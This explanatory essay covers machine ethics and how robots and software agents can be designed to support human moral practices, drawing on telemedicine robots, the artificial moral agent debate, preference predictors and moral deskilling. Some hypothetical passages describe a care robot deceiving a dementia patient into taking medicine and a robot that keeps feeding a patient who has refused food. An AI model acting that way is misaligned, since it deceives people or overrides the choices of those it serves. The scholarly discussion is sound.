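# Designing robots and software agents to support human moral practices instead of replacing them

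## What it means for a machine to fit a moral practice

Robots and computer programs now take part in work that involves moral decisions, such as flying passengers, treating patients and allocating care. Their designers disagree about who or what should make the moral judgements. One school tries to build moral reasoning into the machine. Another tries to design the machine to fit into a larger arrangement in which people continue to judge, answer for outcomes and correct one another.

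By January 2013, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared for hospital use the RP-VITA, a robot that connects a distant doctor to a patient's bedside by video. Its maker, iRobot (2013), announced it as the first self-navigating "remote presence" robot the FDA had cleared. According to Ackerman's *iRobot and InTouch Health Announce RP-VITA Telemedicine Robot*, a clinician clicks on a spot on a map of the hospital, and the robot drives there by itself, checking for obstacles such as IV lines and glass doors. It carries a stethoscope and accepts other instruments, such as an ultrasound machine. It has no arms, so someone at the bedside has to help.

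*Recommendations for Future Development of Artificial Agents* (Deborah Johnson and Merel Noorman, 2014) uses a robot of this kind to show that whether a machine does good or harm depends on the conduct of many people. Engineers must make it run to specification without endangering anyone around it, and the design team must test it adequately. The hospital staff who buy it must check that it will not interfere with the hospital's other procedures. The hospital must train the people who operate and maintain it, and the operators must use it as its makers intended. Ackerman's account adds the doctor on the screen and the FDA's reviewers, who assessed the self-driving function separately from the video link.

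Johnson and Noorman presented a draft of the *Recommendations* at a workshop in January 2013, and the article first appeared in the Winter 2014 issue of *IEEE Technology and Society Magazine*. The magazine posted the same text on its website in 2017.

### The terms, and a case where the fit failed

The RP-VITA is an artificial agent, a robot or program that carries out tasks for people with some independence from moment-to-moment human direction. It forms a sociotechnical system together with the people, rules and institutions through which it works. *A sociotechnical system perspective on AI* (Kudina and van de Poel, 2024) divides such systems into technologies, human agents and "institutions", meaning social rules, whether set by law or by habit. Its example is an algorithm that a government agency uses to look for welfare fraud. The algorithm's fairness depends partly on its code, but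 also on whether civil servants may depart from its advice and whether citizens can object and appeal.

A moral practice is an established way in which people judge, justify, blame, forgive and correct one another in some area of life. One such practice in medicine governs how a doctor tells a patient that he is dying. CBS News' *Fremont Kaiser Patient Told He's Dying Via Tele-Robot Doctor Visit* (2019) describes a case in which a doctor gave this news through a telemedicine robot at a Kaiser Permanente hospital in California. Ernest Quintana, aged 78, was in intensive care with chronic lung disease. His granddaughter was alone with him when a nurse looked in to say that a doctor would be making his rounds. A robot then rolled in, and a doctor on its screen told them that there was no lung left to work with. Quintana was hard of hearing in one ear and the robot could not reach the other side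 of the bed, so his granddaughter had to repeat the news to him. His daughter said afterwards that such news "should be done by a human being and not a machine".

The hospital disputed part of this account, saying that the visit followed earlier conversations in person, that a nurse or physician is always in the room, and that the video link gives a small hospital a critical care specialist at any hour. A palliative care chief at another hospital, who did not know the details of the case, said that video meetings can be warm and that some doctors lack compassion face to face. One case, told mostly by a grieving family, cannot settle whether telemedicine is good for dying patients. It does show that keeping a person in charge of the decision does not by itself make a machine fit a practice. Nothing in the report suggests that the equipment broke down, and a human physician made every judgement,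 but the visit still went badly by the standards of the people it was meant to serve.

What followed was an example of a responsibility practice, the formal and informal rules by which a group settles who must do what and who answers for failure. The hospital had a formal rule about staff in the room, while the family had an informal expectation about how a hospital should deliver such news. The family complained in public, and the hospital explained itself, expressed regret and promised a review. Noorman's *Responsibility practices and unmanned military technologies* (2013) describes responsibility for robotic systems as the outcome of continuing negotiation among the people involved, and the exchange in Fremont looks very much like part of such a negotiation.

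### Two meanings of "autonomous"

Engineers call the RP-VITA's navigation autonomous, a word that causes a good deal of confusion. Johnson and Noorman point out that computer scientists use it to mean a high level of automation, the ability to navigate using a machine model of the surroundings, or simply a programmed response to sensor readings. In *Artificial Moral Agents*, the philosopher Catrin Misselhorn gives what seems to be their common core. A programmed system is autonomous when it acts in a specific situation without a person operating or directly controlling it, and it becomes more autonomous as it gains the capacity to learn or to change how it operates.

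Moral philosophers use "autonomy" differently from engineers. *How to build nice robots* (Stenseke, 2025) describes the Kantian view that an autonomous being acts according to rules it has formulated for itself. This idea is closely tied to free will, intention and responsibility. The RP-VITA picks its route down the corridor, but it does not decide that the visit should take place, and it has no standard of its own by which it could judge the visit a mistake. Someone who confuses the two senses may conclude that the robot can bear responsibility, or that the people around it bear less. *A Normative Approach to Artificial Moral Agency* (Behdadi and Munthe, 2020) replaces "autonomy" with "independence" when restating another theory's conditions for moral agency, because of the serious risk of misunderstanding.

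### Two design aims

An artificial moral agent is a machine built to reason about moral considerations and act on its conclusions without a person deciding in real time. The alternative is a machine that does part of the work but leaves people to make the moral judgments and answer for them.

Misselhorn asks whether a care system for the elderly should alert relatives or a medical service when its user has not moved for a while, and how long it should wait. The user's privacy and independence are reasons to hold off, while their physical health and the relatives' worry are reasons to call. A designer who wants an artificial moral agent gives the machine a method for weighing these reasons and lets it decide, case by case, whether to call. A designer who wants to support human moral practice might instead have the user, the family and a nurse agree beforehand who gets an alert and after how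 long, and let the recipient decide what to do. Both designs include a value judgement, since any waiting time reflects a view about privacy and risk, but in the second, identifiable people made that judgement and can change it when it turns out badly.

James Moor, a philosopher at Dartmouth College, proposed the usual map of this territory in 2006. Moor, in *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots*, distinguishes:

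- ethical impact agents, whose actions have ethical consequences whether anyone intended them or not (a watch that gets its owner to appointments on time);
- implicit ethical agents, whose design has ethical considerations built in, usually for safety (an aircraft's ground-proximity warning);
- explicit ethical agents, which identify and process ethical information and work out what to do when principles conflict;
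- full ethical agents, which also have consciousness, intentionality and free will (normal adult humans).

The RP-VITA belongs to the first two kinds, since it affects patients' welfare and has obstacle avoidance built in. Artificial moral agents belong to the third kind, explicit agents. Moor wanted research to aim for these, and thought that stopping at implicit agents was "to be content with too little". He called explicit agents futuristic in 2009, but *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues, 2020) collected 49 papers describing 48 machines with some explicit sensitivity to ethical considerations, though some of these were designs and not working systems.

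Moor's scale does not separate the two design aims cleanly. Moor (2007), in *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics*, conceded that implicit and explicit agents may sometimes differ only in degree, and Tolmeijer and colleagues complain that he never defined an agent. A bigger problem is that the scale ranks machines by their internal workings, while the dispute between the two schools is largely about who makes the final decision. MedEthEx, a computer program for teaching medical ethics, is Misselhorn's example of a system with high ethical sensitivity and little or no autonomy. Such a program handles explicitly moral material but leaves the decision to a clinician. This kind of decision support is compatible with the second aim, however sophisticated the advice becomes.

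Two arguments favour starting from the practice. Behdadi and Munthe reviewed the long philosophical debate over whether a machine could be a moral agent. On what they call the standard view, moral agency requires rationality, free will or autonomy, and conscious mental states. Functionalists require only the right kinds of behaviour and response. Behdadi and Munthe found that the disputants often meant different things by the same terms, and that the debate was little help in deciding what to do with an actual machine. They propose asking instead how far, and in what way, machines should be included in practices that normally presuppose moral agents. Stenseke, who approaches the question from engineering, similarly recommends that designers fit machines to the norms of the practice in which they will operate instead of trying to replicate human moral agency. His thesis still proposes a framework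 for building some moral capacities into machines, in a form that lets human operators oversee the system and intervene.

Moral practices can be bad. Stenseke notes that slaveholding and misogynist societies refused to recognise as moral agents people who plainly had the capacities for it. A machine that fitted such a practice perfectly would help to entrench it, so "fit" does not seem to mean conforming to whatever people now do. The definition of a moral practice includes people correcting one another, so a machine that made correction harder would fit badly even if everybody found it convenient.

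### What Johnson and Noorman ask of designers

Johnson and Noorman preface their recommendations with the principle that "responsibility for the behavior of artificial agents resides with human beings". They use it to oppose the ideas that machines for which nobody is responsible are inevitable (the so-called responsibility gap) and that machines might be responsible for themselves. They argue that technology develops through the choices of engineers, financiers, lawyers, regulators and users, not by necessity. If someone releases a learning system whose behaviour nobody can predict, it will be because people decided to trust it. Misselhorn argues that the programmers of a Go-playing system cannot anticipate its moves, so it is misleading to say that they made each one. These points are compatible, since a person can choose to let a system act without being able to foresee a particular action.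 For the designer, the principle means being able to say who takes responsibility for the machine before it goes into use, though that person need not approve every action. Johnson and Noorman quote an earlier paper by Mamdani and Pitt, according to which the owner assumes responsibility for everything an agent might do while acting on the owner's behalf.

Their first recommendation is to understand artificial agents as sociotechnical systems. A self-driving car depends on sensors and algorithms, but also on roads, traffic law and other drivers' habits. People who look only at the artefact overlook those who set the conditions for its use, and can then easily believe that nobody was responsible for the result. A designer who accepts the recommendation treats how people will operate, monitor and maintain the machine as part of the design. For the hospital robot, that would include who stands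 at the bedside and what they tell the patient first. Kudina and van de Poel also count rules, such as operating instructions and insurance policies, as part of the designer's job, but they warn that designers can seldom create a whole sociotechnical system from scratch and may have to settle for changing an existing one.

The second is to address responsibility early in development, because early technical choices can rule out some ways of dividing it later. Johnson and Noorman observe that drones had been in development for more than fifty years before discussion of responsibility for them gained momentum. They suggest building in recorders that allow investigators to reconstruct an accident, and designing operators' interfaces with responsible use in mind. Value sensitive design, a method for bringing moral values into technical work from the start, is part of the same effort. Johnson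 and Noorman do not discuss the fact that some of this work has to wait until the setting is known. The RP-VITA's navigation came from a robot called Ava, and an iRobot executive told Ackerman that when the company built Ava it did not yet know which markets the technology might serve, so nobody could have assigned duties to nurses at that stage. Once the setting is known, the remaining work has to happen before the design becomes difficult to change.

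Third, claims about a machine's autonomy should be specific. A drone's ability to land itself on an aircraft carrier has almost nothing to do with choosing targets, and vague claims hide what the operator still has to do. The operator of a drone that flies itself between waypoints under normal conditions may have to step in when conditions become irregular, and can do so only by tracking the aircraft's status all along. The designer should therefore state the task, the conditions under which the machine performs it alone, and what remains for a person. For example, "drives itself to a chosen point in a mapped hospital" meets this standard better than "autonomous medical robot". Labels also matter to the people a machine is used on. After Quintana's death, Kaiser Permanente objected to the word "robot", saying that a live physician had been speaking throughout.

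The fourth recommendation is to think in terms of responsibility practices. Ordinary ideas of responsibility connect one person's actions to an outcome, but they apply poorly when that person controlled and understood only part of what happened. Johnson and Noorman therefore look at how groups actually distribute responsibility. New engineers learn what they must answer for from manuals, codes of ethics and colleagues' reprimands, while soldiers learn it from military law and daily routine. New machines disrupt these arrangements. When drones were introduced, pilots needed new skills and commanders needed new strategies, and the armed forces then had to work out afresh who answered for what. A designer following this advice finds out what people in the setting already expect of one another and what happens when someone falls short. The designer then helps to create conditions, including training,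 procedures and sometimes law, in which people can meet those expectations once the machine is in use.

The magazine ran the article as a commentary, and it should be read as one. Johnson and Noorman argue from examples and report no test of whether teams that follow their recommendations build better systems. Their advice is broad because they address journalists, financiers and policy makers as well as engineers. The largest omission is guidance on what to do when leaving judgments to people makes the outcome worse.

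### The case for automation

That possibility is serious. Moor gives the example of the relief effort in New Orleans after Hurricane Katrina in 2005, which he describes as dangerously incompetent. A machine that tracked supplies and needs across the city might have decided whom to help first more competently than the officials did, and with less bias. Tolmeijer and colleagues report the more general argument that refusing to let a machine act is itself a choice with moral consequences. If self-driving cars would prevent many accidents, keeping them off the roads leads to avoidable deaths. A similar argument supports even the telemedicine robot, since Ackerman compares a doctor on a screen within thirty seconds with one in person after twenty minutes, or no doctor at all.

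Moor grants, however, that people may want more from a decision than better outcomes. Even if a robot were perfectly competent to choose a woman's next meal, she would be justified in wanting to choose it herself. People usually refuse to let other adults, however wise, make their ethical decisions for them, and Moor sees at least as much reason to refuse a robot. On this view, human judgement has value even when it is no more accurate than a robot's.

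People also need judgement when the machine fails. A drone operator who must take over in irregular conditions relies on abilities she seldom uses in normal ones. If people lose moral skill in the same way once a machine handles the routine cases (the worry about moral deskilling), a system could improve ordinary decisions but leave the hardest ones to people who are out of practice. Whether that trade-off is worthwhile would depend on how often the machine fails and how well people cope when it does.

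## Deciding whether to hand a moral decision to a machine

*Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents* (van Wynsberghe and Robbins, 2018) reviews seven reasons supporters have given for building these agents. Supporters have argued that artificial moral agents are inevitable, would prevent harm, would earn more public trust, would refuse to take part in wrongdoing, and would reason better than humans. They have also argued that machines are becoming too complex for programmers to foresee every situation, and that building moral agents would improve people's understanding of morality. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins find none of these reasons convincing and want a moratorium on selling robots that supposedly reason about ethics.

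In *Making Moral Machines*, Formosa and Ryan answer each objection and conclude that some machines in some settings should be artificial moral agents. *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (Poulsen, Byford and colleagues, 2019) collects separate replies from eight authors, who often contradict one another. Sison and Redín (2021) later reviewed the dispute in *A neo-aristotelian perspective on the need for artificial moral agents (AMAs)* and sided mostly with the critics.

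### Reasons that carry little weight on their own

The argument from inevitability is that robots will meet moral problems in hospitals, homes and armies, so somebody will have to equip them to solve those problems. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins answer with Corti, a program that listens to emergency calls and tells the operator when the caller's speech and breathing suggest a heart attack. Lives depend on the call, but the operator makes the decision. A machine can therefore work in a morally serious setting without having a moral role. Formosa and Ryan concede that inevitability is not in itself a reason in favour of anything. The roboticist Alan Winfield, writing in Poulsen and colleagues, agrees that machines with explicit moral reasoning are not inevitable.

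The argument still holds in a narrower form, as a warning to anyone planning to automate a whole job. Fabio Fossa, another contributor to that joint reply, argues that if a task calls for moral judgement when a person does it, automating the whole task hands over the judgement too, whether or not the designers considered it. Driving is such a task, and emergency dispatch would become one if Corti also sent the ambulances. Sison and Redín insist that people still choose what to automate, and Fossa says much the same.

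Critics also dispute the argument that moral reasoning would increase public trust in machines. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins ask whether the public would be trusting the algorithm, its designers or the development process. Opening the algorithm to scrutiny could address the first, a code of conduct the second and certification the third, and none of these requires a moral machine. Formosa and Ryan accept that moral reasoning could raise or lower trust. For example, a care robot might become less trustworthy if it deceived a patient with dementia into taking her medicine because it calculated that doing so was morally right. Winfield, in Poulsen and colleagues, pointed out that no field trial had tested the claim. He expects people to trust a robot that behaves predictably and can answer questions such as "what would you do if I fell down?"

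The critics argue that programming an ethical theory teaches us little about morality, because human judgement depends on emotion, circumstance and evolutionary history. But Formosa and Ryan cite MedEthEx, the medical ethics program, whose developers say they used it to derive a previously unstated principle from experts' judgements. If so, that is a reason for laboratory research, which the two sides barely disagree about. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins wanted their moratorium partly to give academics time to study the subject.

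### Whether a safe machine is enough

The argument from harm prevention is more serious. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins observe that lawn mowers have guards and lift doors have sensors, and that nobody thought either needed moral reasoning. They say that if engineers want to stop robots from hurting people, they should build safe robots and call them safe. Calling a machine "moral" encourages users to believe that it cares about them.

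Formosa and Ryan describe three situations in which safety alone would not be enough:

- doing nothing lets harm happen, as when someone falls into a river beside a robot that has been careful not to push them;
- the safety of one person conflicts with the safety of another, as when a robotic triage nurse has too little medicine to go round;
- safety conflicts with another value, as when a competent patient refuses medication.

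They add that a machine should take over the judgement only where passing it to a human would be impossible, too slow, too inefficient or otherwise inappropriate. Fossa's example in Poulsen and colleagues is similar to the case of the refused medication. A very ill patient of sound mind decides to stop eating, and a robot keeps feeding her without hurting her. Many people would say that the robot is wronging her even though it is safe.

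These examples show that ethics is more than safety, which the critics had already granted, but they don't show who should do the weighing. Sison and Redín suggest that people could keep out of the space between the robot and the river, that designers could build a separate robot for rescues, and that the law could require a human in triage. In Poulsen and colleagues, Alejandro Rosas expects that very capable machines will one day need moral reasoning, but he thinks self-driving cars facing an unavoidable collision should simply follow programming that complies with the law. Legislators would then make the moral choice beforehand, and the car would carry it out. The remaining disagreement is over premises. Formosa and Ryan count inefficiency as a possible reason for leaving the human out, while Sison and Redín ask what anyone gains from a quick decision by a machine that cannot take responsibility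 for it.

Critics who argue from complexity propose restricting where unpredictable machines may operate. The designers of AlphaGo, Google's Go-playing program, could not foresee its moves, but this worried nobody because it could only play Go. Formosa and Ryan reply that self-driving cars would be of little use in a fenced area, and that confining them there would leave everyone else exposed to more dangerous human drivers. Events have supported them on this point. In 2021, Sison and Redín cited a projection that the transformation to self-driving cars was thirty years away. By November 2026, Waymo's driverless cars were giving more than half a million rides a week, and the company had found that they had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026). This is evidence for automated driving, but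 we can infer little from it about artificial moral agents, because a car can avoid a crash without weighing one life against another.

The last reason in this group is that a moral machine could refuse to serve a bad purpose. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins imagine a woman who has been drinking and needs to drive away from a violent partner, but her car detects alcohol and will not start. For them, the case shows how hard it is to define misuse in advance. Formosa and Ryan reply that an ordinary alcohol lock cannot take her situation into account, whereas a moral machine might. An override, which lets a person reject or reverse what the machine does, would also let her drive away, and she could explain herself afterwards. Winfield worries about how easily a moral machine could be altered. In an experiment he describes in Poulsen and colleagues, changing less than one line of code turned an ethical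 robot into a competitive or aggressive one. A machine with its ethics in a few lines of code is an obvious target for attackers.

### Whether machines would reason better

Some supporters hope machines will make better moral decisions than people because they would be impartial, tireless and free of the selfishness that evolution left in humans. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins raise three difficulties. Judging which decisions are morally better requires a standard of moral truth, and philosophers do not agree on one. Emotions may be necessary to moral judgement, and machines lack them. People who leave moral reasoning to machines may also lose the skill.

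Rosas replies in Poulsen and colleagues that hardly anyone would dismiss human rights as a fiction just because we lack a finished moral theory, so there is already some shared knowledge to build on. In the same paper, Susan Leigh Anderson and Michael Anderson, who develop ethical robots for elder care, concede that nobody should let a machine act autonomously where there is no consensus on the right behaviour, which leaves contested matters to people. Formosa and Ryan go further, arguing that in a split-second emergency a human driver can only act on instinct, while a self-driving car could take moral considerations into account, and that this is better whatever the ultimate truth about ethics.

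Progress can overturn any objection that rests on machines reasoning badly, and it has already weakened several. In 2019 Winfield wrote that the only explicit ethical agents were a handful of minimal laboratory prototypes. General-purpose language models now answer moral questions from the public every day. In *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise*, Dillion, Mondal and colleagues (2025) asked Americans to rate ethical advice from OpenAI's GPT-4o, which newer models have since overtaken, and from The Ethicist, the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah's advice column in the New York Times. The raters found the model's advice slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct.

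People seem to distrust machine advisers more than the advice they give. *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian and distrust utilitarian moral advisors* (Myers and Everett, 2025) reports four studies, with 2,604 participants, in which people trusted human moral advisers more than artificial ones. Even participants who agreed with the machine's advice expected to disagree with the machine more often in future than with a human. Neither result shows which adviser was right. Ratings measure readers' impressions of advice, and a fluent, balanced answer may impress readers whatever its merits. Still, the ratings make it hard to keep assuming that people will find a machine's moral reasoning crude.

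### Objections that better reasoning would not answer

Other objections would apply even if the machine reasoned perfectly. Moor points out that a woman may want to choose her own meal, however good the robot's choice. People could also lose moral skill, and better machines would probably make this worse by giving them less reason to decide for themselves. Sison and Redín add that a machine selects the means to a goal someone else has given it and cannot answer for the result. Formosa and Ryan treat responsibility as a practical problem. The law can make an owner or manufacturer liable for a machine, much as it makes people liable for their dogs. The victim would then be compensated, but there would still be no person who made the decision and can explain it.

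The most far-reaching objection is that a machine can follow moral rules but cannot share in a moral practice as people do. Nurses do more than apply a rule for restraining confused patients. They argue about whether it is right, complain when it hurts someone, and sometimes get it changed. Each has a say because they can all hold one another to account. According to this objection, a machine is like a well-trained dog, which keeps the rules of the house but had no part in making them. Even a machine that followed moral rules very reliably would differ in kind from a human colleague, and training it to follow more rules would not change that.

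The claim that machines cannot criticise a rule is the weaker part of this objection, because language models already do so when asked, sometimes well. The stronger part concerns who has the standing to criticise it. A nurse who wants the rule changed will have to work under the new one and answer to patients and colleagues for how she applies it, and a program will not. People can still delegate many tasks to a machine that applies a rule competently, as long as they keep the power to set and change the rule.

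Stenseke shares the interest in practices but still wants to build moral machines. He argues in his thesis that designers should develop them "bottom-up", by which he means starting from the moral and non-moral aspects of the practice in which the machines will work. Machine ethicists often use the same term for training a system on many examples of moral judgements. For the care system that must decide when to raise the alarm about a motionless resident, the non-moral aspects would include how long that resident usually naps, how often the sensors fail and how fast a nurse can get there at night. Knowing such things makes some dilemmas less serious. If a nurse looks in every twenty minutes anyway, the machine has little left to decide. This is good advice for anyone who has decided to build a moral machine, but studying the practice closely may equally show that a particular person ought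 to keep the decision.

### Checking compliance and making decisions

Much moral work consists of applying existing rules. In *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?*, Nyilasy, Hito and colleagues (2026) call this moral compliance and distinguish it from moral decision-making. For example, if a clothing company has adopted international standards against forced labour, whoever checks its suppliers applies those standards without deciding whether forced labour is wrong.

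In four of their five experiments, participants read about a company that had put either an AI system or a human in charge of such checks. The descriptions of the work were otherwise the same, and participants learned that the company had a financial motive to cut corners. They then rated the company from 1 to 7, mostly on how likely they were to buy from it.

| Study | Participants analysed | Company | Average with AI | Average with human |
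|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 259 adults | athletic shoes | 4.88 | 4.53 |
| 2 | 203 students | milk | 5.14 | 4.64 |
| 2 | 193 other students | T-shirts | 4.86 | 4.48 |
| 3 | 299 adults | bank | 5.24 | 4.21 |
| 4 | 601 adults, divided between this version and the next | athletic shoes, no history given | 4.85 | 4.53 |
| 4 | (the rest of the 601) | athletic shoes, checker had earlier put profit before ethics | 3.49 | 3.19 |

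The AI scored higher each time. The gap was small for shoes in Study 1 (about a quarter of a standard deviation, the usual measure of how far individual answers spread) and fairly large for the bank (about three quarters). Nyilasy and colleagues explain that people suspect a human checker of having something to gain more than they suspect an AI. In the bank study, participants did rate the human higher for ulterior motives, at 4.36 against 3.02.

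Study 4 did not confirm this explanation. If suspicion of the human causes the gap, telling participants that the checker, human or AI, had a record of putting profit first should close it. The gap barely changed. The researchers conclude that the belief in human self-interest is too strong for one sentence to remove, and participants did still suspect the human more. That may be right, but something else about AI could also have appealed to them.

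Study 5 asked 302 American adults whether an AI or a human would produce more ethical outcomes, on a slider from 0 (the human) to 100 (the AI). Those who read about a compliance role averaged 46.9, and those who read about a role that involved deciding what the company's moral standards should be averaged 34.5. People were therefore more willing to accept AI for compliance, by about a third of a standard deviation, but both averages were below the midpoint, so they did not prefer the AI to a human even for that role. In the compliance group, 35% mentioned the AI's lack of ulterior motives, compared with 18% in the decision group. In the decision group, 52% said that moral matters need a human, compared with 33% in the compliance group.

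All five studies measured reactions to short descriptions of imaginary companies. No participant saw an AI check anything, so the results don't show how well an AI would do the job. The roles are also harder to separate in practice than in the experiments. For example, if a supplier's workers owe their recruiters several months' wages, someone has to decide whether this amounts to forced labour, and the written standard may not settle the question. A company that uses AI for checking would be wise to have it pass such cases to a person.

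### Predicting what a patient would have chosen

Suppose an eighty-year-old woman is unconscious after a stroke and has left no instructions. Her doctors could put her on a ventilator, and they ask her son what she would have wanted. Medical ethicists call this substituted judgement, in which the relative tries to make the choice the patient would have made.

Relatives are not especially good at predicting which treatments a patient would want. *The Accuracy of Surrogate Decision Makers* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2006) combined 16 studies covering 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates, the people who would decide for them. Researchers asked the patients which treatments they would want in imagined situations and asked the surrogates to guess the answers. The surrogates guessed correctly 68% of the time. For a choice between accepting and refusing treatment, random guessing would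 be right half the time. Surrogates did no better when the patient had chosen them or when the two had discussed the patient's wishes beforehand.

*Modal Preferences Predict Elderly Patients' Life-Sustaining Treatment Preferences as Well as Patients' Chosen Surrogates Do* (Smucker, Houts and colleagues, 2000) reports that a very crude method, assuming that each patient wants what most patients want, works about as well as asking the surrogate the patient chose. *Use of a Patient Preference Predictor to Help Make Medical Decisions for Incapacitated Patients* (Rid and Wendler, 2014) proposes improving on this with a statistical model. Researchers would survey many people about their treatment preferences and personal characteristics, and the model would then estimate what an incapacitated patient with similar characteristics would want.

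*A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) proposes fine-tuning a language model on the patient's own material, such as her writings, health records and earlier treatment choices. This would address the complaint that the statistical model treats her as merely an example of her age group and religion. However, the paper doesn't include a trial showing that such a predictor predicts her preferences better than a relative does.

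The case for a predictor is strong. If the aim is to do what the patient would have wanted, a more accurate method respects her more. A predictor would also help patients who have no relatives, and it might spare families some suffering. Wendler and Rid (2011), in *The Effect on Surrogates of Making Treatment Decisions for Others*, reviewed the research on this burden and found that at least a third of surrogates suffered emotionally from having to decide, often for months and sometimes for years.

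In *Improving Medical Decisions for Incapacitated Persons*, the psychiatrist Scott Kim (2014) doubts that accurately predicting patients' preferences is the right target. People's stated preferences about future treatment are only 60% to 80% stable, so nobody could show that a predictor does better than that. Some people have no settled preference to predict. Many others express their autonomy by trusting someone they love to decide, and do not much mind whether that person correctly guesses what they would have said.

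Kim's last point is that deciding for a relative is itself a moral practice. Besides estimating a probability, the son in the example talks to his sister, remembers how their mother spoke of her own father's death, hears what the doctors think, and makes a decision that he can explain to the family and will have to live with. If his mother wanted him to do this for her, letting a perfect predictor decide instead would go against that wish, even though it would satisfy her wishes about ventilators.

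Better software could answer the doubts about accuracy but not this objection. The objection also doesn't apply to everyone, since some people would much rather have the accurate answer, or would want above all to spare their children the decision. It seems sensible to ask people which they would prefer while they can still say. For those who never said, a predictor could serve as decision support. The son would see the estimate, and ideally the passages in his mother's own writing behind it, but he would still decide. He might defer to the number because disagreeing with it feels like disobeying her, so how the hospital presents it matters a good deal.

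### A test that works without a doctor

Medicine has accepted full automation elsewhere. People with diabetes need regular checks for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can lead to blindness. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports the main trial of IDx-DR, an autonomous test for the condition, in 900 people with diabetes. With no specialist reading the images at the point of care, the system correctly identified 87.2% of people who had the condition (its sensitivity) and 90.7% of those who did not (its specificity). These figures met the targets the FDA had required in advance, and the agency allowed the system onto the market in April 2018.

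The system missed about 13 in every 100 people with the condition, and some of them could lose sight that earlier treatment would have saved. Deciding how to balance missed cases against false alarms is a value judgement, but people made it in advance and the machine only applies it. Almost everyone agrees that finding the disease is good, and specialists can examine the same eyes to establish how often the system is wrong. A patient with a positive result sees an eye specialist, who can correct a false alarm, and a patient with a negative result returns for another test the following year.

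The preference predictor lacks most of these advantages. No one can check its answer for the woman with the stroke, because only she could confirm it. If the doctors withhold the ventilator and she dies, the decision can't be reversed. Her son may also reasonably feel that the decision was his to make, whereas people don't feel that way about grading a photograph of a retina.

### Questions for the decision

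The five questions below synthesize the arguments and cases above. No author proposes them as a set, and nobody has tested whether designers who use them make better decisions.

- Do the people affected disagree about the values at stake? If they do, people should settle the matter, or at least choose the rule that the machine will apply. The Andersons' limit on autonomous machines is a good default. Agreement on a general rule can also hide disagreement about cases, as with the indebted workers.
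- Is there time for a person to decide? In emergency braking, and in some emergencies in the air, there is not. Where time is short and values are contested as well, people can still make the choice beforehand and in public, as Rosas suggests for collisions. Being slow or expensive is a weaker objection to a human decision than being impossible, and a designer who relies on it should say so.
- Can someone reverse the act? A false alarm from an eye test costs a patient an appointment. Withdrawing life support is final. The harder an act is to undo, the stronger the case for having a person approve it first.
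- Is checking the machine's answer cheaper than working it out again? An auditor can quickly confirm that a supplier's certificate has expired, so a machine can do the searching and a person the confirming. To check whether a machine has rightly balanced a patient's safety against her independence, a nurse would have to think the whole case through herself. At that point the machine saves her little, and she may be tempted to approve its answer without doing the thinking.
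- Does anyone have a claim to an answer from a human being? A family that has lost someone, or a patient turned away in triage, may want to know who decided and why, and to argue with that person. An accurate explanation printed by the machine would not meet that claim. If such a claim exists, the designer needs to know before the system goes into use who will answer it, and whether that person will have had enough of a hand in the decision to do so honestly.

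## What automation does to moral skill

Moral skill is the practised ability to notice what matters morally in a situation, weigh it and act well. People may lose this ability, or never acquire it, if machines remove the occasions for practising it. The philosopher Shannon Vallor gave this worry, known as moral deskilling, its most influential form. *The Future of Military Virtue* (Vallor, 2013) applies it to soldiers, but most of the argument also applies to nurses, doctors and anyone else whose work includes moral decisions.

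### Vallor's argument

Vallor starts from Aristotle's account of virtue, in which people become honest by telling the truth many times, at first with guidance from someone who is already honest. Eventually they learn whom to tell, when, in what way and how much. Besides habit, this takes practical wisdom, the ability to see what a particular situation demands and adapt to it quickly.

Moral skill is know-how, which Vallor considers necessary but not sufficient for virtue. A nurse who knows how to break bad news gently but does it only when her supervisor is watching has the skill without the virtue. Another nurse may care a great deal but do it badly because she has never learned how, so good intentions won't be enough if moral skill disappears.

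To acquire moral skill, people need examples to imitate, some motivation, and enough opportunities to practise. *Rituals and Machines* (2019), a later discussion of Vallor's argument, adds that they need appropriate feedback. Automation can interfere by taking over the task, so that the person no longer practises, or by leaving her the task but hiding how her decisions turned out.

Vallor borrows the last step from the sociology of work. Automated machine tools made machinists' skills less valuable, and she argues that automated weapons could do the same to the moral skills of soldiers who no longer decide when to use force. In *Lethal Autonomous Weapons and the Rise of Violence without Moral Restraints*, Güneysu (2026) also expects soldiers to slacken, and military ethics to decline over a longer period, because soldiers learn many of its rules by repetition on the job.

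The argument describes a mechanism but does not show how often it operates. Vallor acknowledges that whether a given technology deskills its users is "an empirical question". Computers freed many office workers from filing and copying to do more demanding work, and some people in the 1920s wrongly feared that the telephone would ruin everyone's capacity for moral interaction. The effect depends largely on how many occasions for judgement a machine removes and whether it creates others.

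### Why a supervisor may not be enough

Vallor argues that the risk to moral skill remains significant even when a person is "on the loop", watching a machine that acts by itself and stepping in when necessary. In a 2015 passage quoted in Hovd's *Tools of war and virtue* (2023), she says that a legitimate supervisor must have more experience and practical wisdom than whoever they supervise. The first supervisors of autonomous weapons would have this experience because they served before the weapons arrived, but Vallor asks what wisdom later supervisors could offer. She doubts that training would provide it, since soldiers cannot acquire the military virtues in a classroom "or even in a simulator", where success and failure lack lifelong moral consequences.

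A similar problem could arise with the system that decides when to raise the alarm about a motionless resident in a care home. A nurse who spent ten years deciding when to disturb residents can tell that the system is too quick to wake one and too slow to check on another, but a nurse who has only ever approved its choices has little to compare them with. She may also follow the system out of automation bias, the tendency to go along with a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it.

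A nurse who supervises an automated system and decides every case that is difficult for it still gets practice, perhaps more useful practice than a night of routine checks would provide. The risk to moral skill is greatest when people rarely intervene, and when newcomers have no easier cases to learn on.

### How technology could raise moral skill

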